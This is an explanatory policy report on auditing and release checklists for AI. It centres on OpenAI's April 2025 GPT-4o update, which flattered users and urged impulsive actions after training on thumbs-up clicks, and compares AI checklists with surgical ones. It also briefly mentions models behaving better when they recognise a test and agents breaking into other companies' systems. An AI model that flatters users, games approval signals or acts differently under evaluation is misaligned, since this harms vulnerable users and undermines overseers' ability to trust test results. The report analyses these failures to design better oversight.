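In November 2026, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris call for AI safety and security together with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

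Like the 2024 Seoul commitments, the call is international but is not a treaty. It contains no clear means of enforcement, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit. Google and Meta had both accepted outside assessment in the White House Accord two months earlier, so not signing the call does not mean that they reject such assessment. The common standards may be the most useful part, because an assessor can compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's results if both companies follow one standard for outside tests in Paris and Washington.

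### What customers and insurers could ask for

Companies that buy AI products have their own reasons to want an audit. Desai advises them to find out who did the assessment, which safeguards it covered and what it left out. AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now sell a package for this market. It combines an established examination of how a business protects its customers' data with technical tests of its agents. The two organisations repeat the tests every quarter, which partly addresses the problem of outdated findings.

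The existence of this package suggests that some customers ask for such evidence, but most of the people who report this demand sell the evidence themselves. The package is also aimed at businesses that offer AI agents, and passing it would not show that a frontier model was safe to release.

Insurers could put more pressure on developers, because they lose money when a covered model causes harm. But some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who urge governments to decide quickly. They also want public agencies to buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit insurance for AI-related risks.

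If a government adopted that rule, a developer that wanted public contracts would have to find an insurer, and the insurer could demand an audit before setting a price. It might accept an AAL-1 report for a small policy and insist on AAL-2 for a large one. There is little public evidence yet that insurers make such demands of frontier developers.

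## How a failure becomes a checklist item, and whether required checklists work

Insurers and auditors can hold a developer only to what a checklist requires, so the wording of each item matters. A failed update to GPT-4o is a good case for practicing this drafting, because OpenAI explained in detail how the update got through its tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began sending its GPT‑4o update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT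 had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early assessment was that training caused the fault. The update added a reward to the reinforcement learning stage based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

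The update went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on sessions with experienced staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported reason to stop |
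| A trial with a small number of users | Clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for flattery.

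The user trial was a particularly poor check because it counted the same kind of clicks that had helped train the model. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their clicks will do well in a trial that counts clicks.

OpenAI then had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to:

- treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative
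- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some versions before launch
- improve its automated tests and user trials
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

An outsider can check the last promise by reading the release notes, and an auditor inside the company could find out whether the sycophancy tests exist. The promise to block launches is the most important, but OpenAI did not specify who decides or how serious a tester's doubt has to be to stop a launch.

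### Three drafts of one item

The drafts below are illustrations, and no authority has adopted them. The first is too vague:

> Before releasing a model, the developer takes appropriate steps to prevent excessive flattery.

OpenAI could have claimed to meet this in April 2025. It had rules against sycophancy, it had run several kinds of tests, and users had liked the result. A drafter who reacts to this problem by adding detail may end up with an item that is too narrow:

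> Before releasing a chatbot trained on thumbs-up clicks, the developer asks it a list of 200 questions and confirms that it praises the user in fewer than 5% of its answers.

Anyone could check this item, but a developer could avoid it by training on some other sign of approval, such as how long people keep chatting. The developer could also train the model on the 200 questions. A model that passes might still encourage a furious user to send a threatening email, and a model could fail for praising work that deserved it.

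A workable version is precise about who does what and when, and leaves the developer some choice of tests:

| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer plans to offer the public a new model, or an update of any size that changes how an existing model answers. |
| Responsible person | A named executive, whose pay does not depend on the product's use or revenue, decides on the release. |
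| Act | Staff test for behaviour that the developer's own published rules discourage, and at least one test does not rely on users' approval. Five experienced testers write down any doubts. The executive answers each doubt in writing before the release, with a further test or with reasons for going ahead. |
| Record | The developer keeps the results, doubts and signed answers for five years, and publishes the model's known limitations on the day of release. |
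| Permitted exception | To stop harm that is already happening, the developer may restore an earlier version or change the model's instructions at once. It completes the other steps within three working days. |
| Date of review | The authors of the list review this item 12 months after publishing it. If they have not renewed it after 18 months, it lapses. |

Most of this wording comes directly from the April failure. The trigger covers updates of any size because OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. The exception would have allowed the emergency change that OpenAI made on the Sunday night.

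This draft would still have allowed OpenAI to release the update. The executive could have told the testers that users liked the new version, but would have had to put that in writing next to a specific doubt, and might have preferred to order another test. For example, a tester could have spent an afternoon asking the model for its opinion of some obviously bad plans.

The draft also has weaknesses. Testers may stop writing down doubts if each one delays a launch, and a company can choose five agreeable testers. An auditor could look for signs of this by comparing notes from several releases, since five testers who recorded no doubts all year probably did not look hard for problems. A stricter item would let any tester veto a release, but a vague feeling could then block a harmless update, and the company would have even more reason to pick testers who keep quiet.

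Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* says medical checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in the real world. The workable draft is also long for a single item, so a checklist of such items should contain only a few.

### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers have long argued about how much the law should settle in advance. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because officials decide beforehand what is too fast. A duty to drive carefully is a standard, because a court decides after the accident what care required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule usually costs more to create, because officials have to work out the right answer first, while a standard usually costs more to use, because a company has to work out the answer before it acts and a court has to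 do so again afterwards. Rules are also more likely to influence what people do if people can cheaply find out how they apply.

The choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will use the rule before it goes out of date. If a rule costs an extra C to write and saves s each time someone uses it, it pays for itself after C/s uses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precise rule on testing chatbots costs $3 million more to write than a general duty, and saves $150,000 in lawyers' and experts' fees per release. It pays for itself after 20 releases. If developers make 40 such releases a year, this takes six months. If they make ten a year and the rule is obsolete after one year, it saves only $1.5 million before it has to be rewritten.

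When technology changes fast, precision therefore takes more work, because the writers must revise the rules more often and each version gets used fewer times. The writers are also more likely to get the content wrong. Kaplow discusses the danger that rules cover too much or too little, and the narrow draft does both, since it can stop harmless praise and miss dangerous encouragement.

However, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) explains that how detailed a requirement is and when it is set are separate choices. A deadline of 20 business days is a rule set in advance, but a very simple one. A court deciding what reasonable testing required may go into great detail, but only after the event. A checklist item can therefore fix some matters in advance and leave others open. The workable draft fixes the procedure, which goes out of date slowly because an executive can sign off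 on a kind of model that nobody has imagined yet. It leaves open the choice of tests, which go out of date quickly. The EU's Code ended up with a similar mixture, setting deadlines in days but no performance indicators.

The open part can be hard to enforce. A developer knows its own models and costs better than a regulator does, so it can claim that a stricter test would have been impractical, and the regulator will struggle to prove otherwise. If penalties depend on the open part, a court may also refuse to enforce it, as in *LabMD*.

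### What should expire, and when

An expiry date limits the damage from an item that has become useless, but if the item lapses automatically, a company that dislikes it only has to delay the review. If the item instead stays in force until somebody replaces it, companies may spend years on a test that no longer finds anything. The workable draft is meant to avoid both outcomes by giving its authors six months between the review and the lapse.

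deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, would instead put an expiry date on a company's evidence that its system is safe. His "conformance record" is a claim that one exact version of a system fails less often than a stated limit in the situations where people use it. The version includes the system's prompts and tools as well as the model. The record also specifies how many uses it covers and what takes over when it ends. It ends when that number runs out, when monitoring raises an alarm or when anybody changes the system. OpenAI's April update would have needed a new record, however subtle the company thought the change was.

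If a regulation required such records, deVadoss argues, a company that kept running its system after its record expired would be negligent per se. He compares the record to an airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the aircraft is properly maintained. If the list were voluntary, however, an expired record would only be some evidence of carelessness, as with the playground guidelines in *Elledge*.

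Frequent renewal also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. In one of deVadoss's examples, the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, and a system passes an audit of 400 cases if it fails 11 or fewer. A system with a true failure rate of 5% would fail 20 on average and has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, but these small chances add up over many renewals. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 renewals in which about 30% of the versions fell just short of acceptable. When the test was equally strict each time, at least one bad version passed in 23% of the sequences. When he made the test stricter at each renewal, that fell to 1%, but only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. A regulator would have to decide whether it is worse to pass a bad version or reject an acceptable one.

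Another of his calculations is relevant to the April update. Suppose that 1% of a system's use involves people in a mental health crisis, and the system fails them 15% of the time but everyone else only 2% of the time. It would still have an 85% chance of passing the 400-case audit, because the audit would include only about four of these people. Without deliberately selecting such people, the auditor would need about 31,200 cases to get a reliable result for them. OpenAI's trial relied on averages, so it could have hidden harm to a small group in the same way. All of deVadoss's evidence comes from calculations and simulations rather than tests of a real AI system.

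### Surgical checklists before and after they became compulsory

The best evidence on whether a required checklist reduces harm comes from other fields, because no comparable studies exist of release checklists for AI. Surgery has some of the largest studies. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist that the surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and a nurse confirms that nobody has left a sponge or needle inside the patient.

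*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, which made using one compulsory in practice.

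| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| When the hospitals adopted the list | 2007–2008 | 2008–2010 |
| Hospitals | 8, each with a local project leader and a full-time data collector | 101, nearly all those that perform surgery in the province |
| Size of the comparison | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
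| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Evidence that staff used the list | Researchers recorded six safety steps for each patient | Hospitals reported their own compliance |

Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The best estimate was that the odds of death fell by 9%, and the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the drop in the table was real, the checklist prevented about 64 deaths in three months. But the study rules out, at the usual level of confidence, that the checklist cut deaths by almost half across the province.

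### Why the results differ

One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the list. Hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the accompanying editorial, doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Evidence cited by Urbach and colleagues supports his doubts. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients with a complete checklist and did not fall among the others.

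The Dutch figures are partly misleading as evidence for using the list properly, because staff are more likely to skip steps in an emergency, when the patient is also more likely to die. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38% of emergency operations. Dutch patients with incomplete lists may therefore have died more often because they were already in greater danger. Urbach and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference.

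Others think that teamwork made the difference. The eight hospitals had committed leaders, training and visits from the researchers. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate about whether the checklist or the change in culture around it saved lives. Apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects combined the list with extensive team training or used a much longer list. Ontario did not require formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals used a special intervention or educational programme, so a lack of training explains Ontario's result only if most of these programmes were superficial.

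The original result may also have been too optimistic. People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room didn't affect the result, but the staff knew about the project either way. At the first site in their tables, the share of patients who received all six recorded safety steps barely changed (94.1% before, 94.2% after), yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, the Hawthorne effect or chance could explain this.

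At another site, the checklist explains the improvement much more convincingly. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Hospitals that already did most of the listed steps had less to gain. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, including one in Toronto, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

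South Carolina also had a statewide programme, Safe Surgery 2015, which Urbach and colleagues cite as similar in approach to Ontario's. If some hospitals complete such a programme and others don't, researchers can get better evidence by comparing the two groups over the same years. Neither the eight-hospital study nor the Ontario study had such a comparison group. But hospitals that finish a programme are probably more committed to safety than those that drop out, so part of any difference between them would not be due to the checklist.

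Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies and finds that improvements were inconsistent. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of which was a randomised trial. Overall, the evidence is consistent with a modest benefit that depends on how well hospitals implement the checklist. It gives little support to the idea that a government can reproduce the 2009 study's results just by making the checklist compulsory.

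### What carries over to AI

The lesson about self-reported compliance applies best to AI developers. A developer can report that it completed every step, as the Ontario hospitals did, but readers of that report would learn little about how well the steps were done. An auditor would learn more by picking a few releases at random, reading the testers' original notes and asking the testers what happened next.

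The surgical checklist's pause before the first cut is also a good model. The surgeon, the anaesthesia staff and the nurses each go over their concerns aloud while there is still time to act on them. OpenAI's testers expressed their doubts before the April launch, but the company had no rule requiring anyone to resolve them. The workable draft copies this pause by requiring an answer to each doubt.

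Other parts of the surgical evidence apply less well to AI. Some items on the WHO list already had strong support when they were added. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-timed antibiotics alone had reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. The list mainly had to get people to do what already worked. No comparable evidence shows how much harm a sycophancy test before release prevents, so a developer could follow an AI checklist perfectly and still prevent little harm.

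Researchers will also find it much harder to measure the benefit, because developers release few models. Ontario's hospitals performed over 200,000 operations in the periods studied, and the result was still uncertain. Suppose 5% of frontier releases lead to a serious incident and a checklist would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 900 releases with the checklist and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Researchers will therefore have to rely on indirect measures, such as how many faults the required tests catch before release and how many they miss.

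The dangers in surgery also change slowly. Bleeding, infection and operating on the wrong side of the body were risks in 2008 and still are. But in AI, a sycophancy test written after April 2025 would have done nothing to stop the agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which isn't a problem in surgery. For this reason, deVadoss wants auditors to check a secret random sample of the system's real work.
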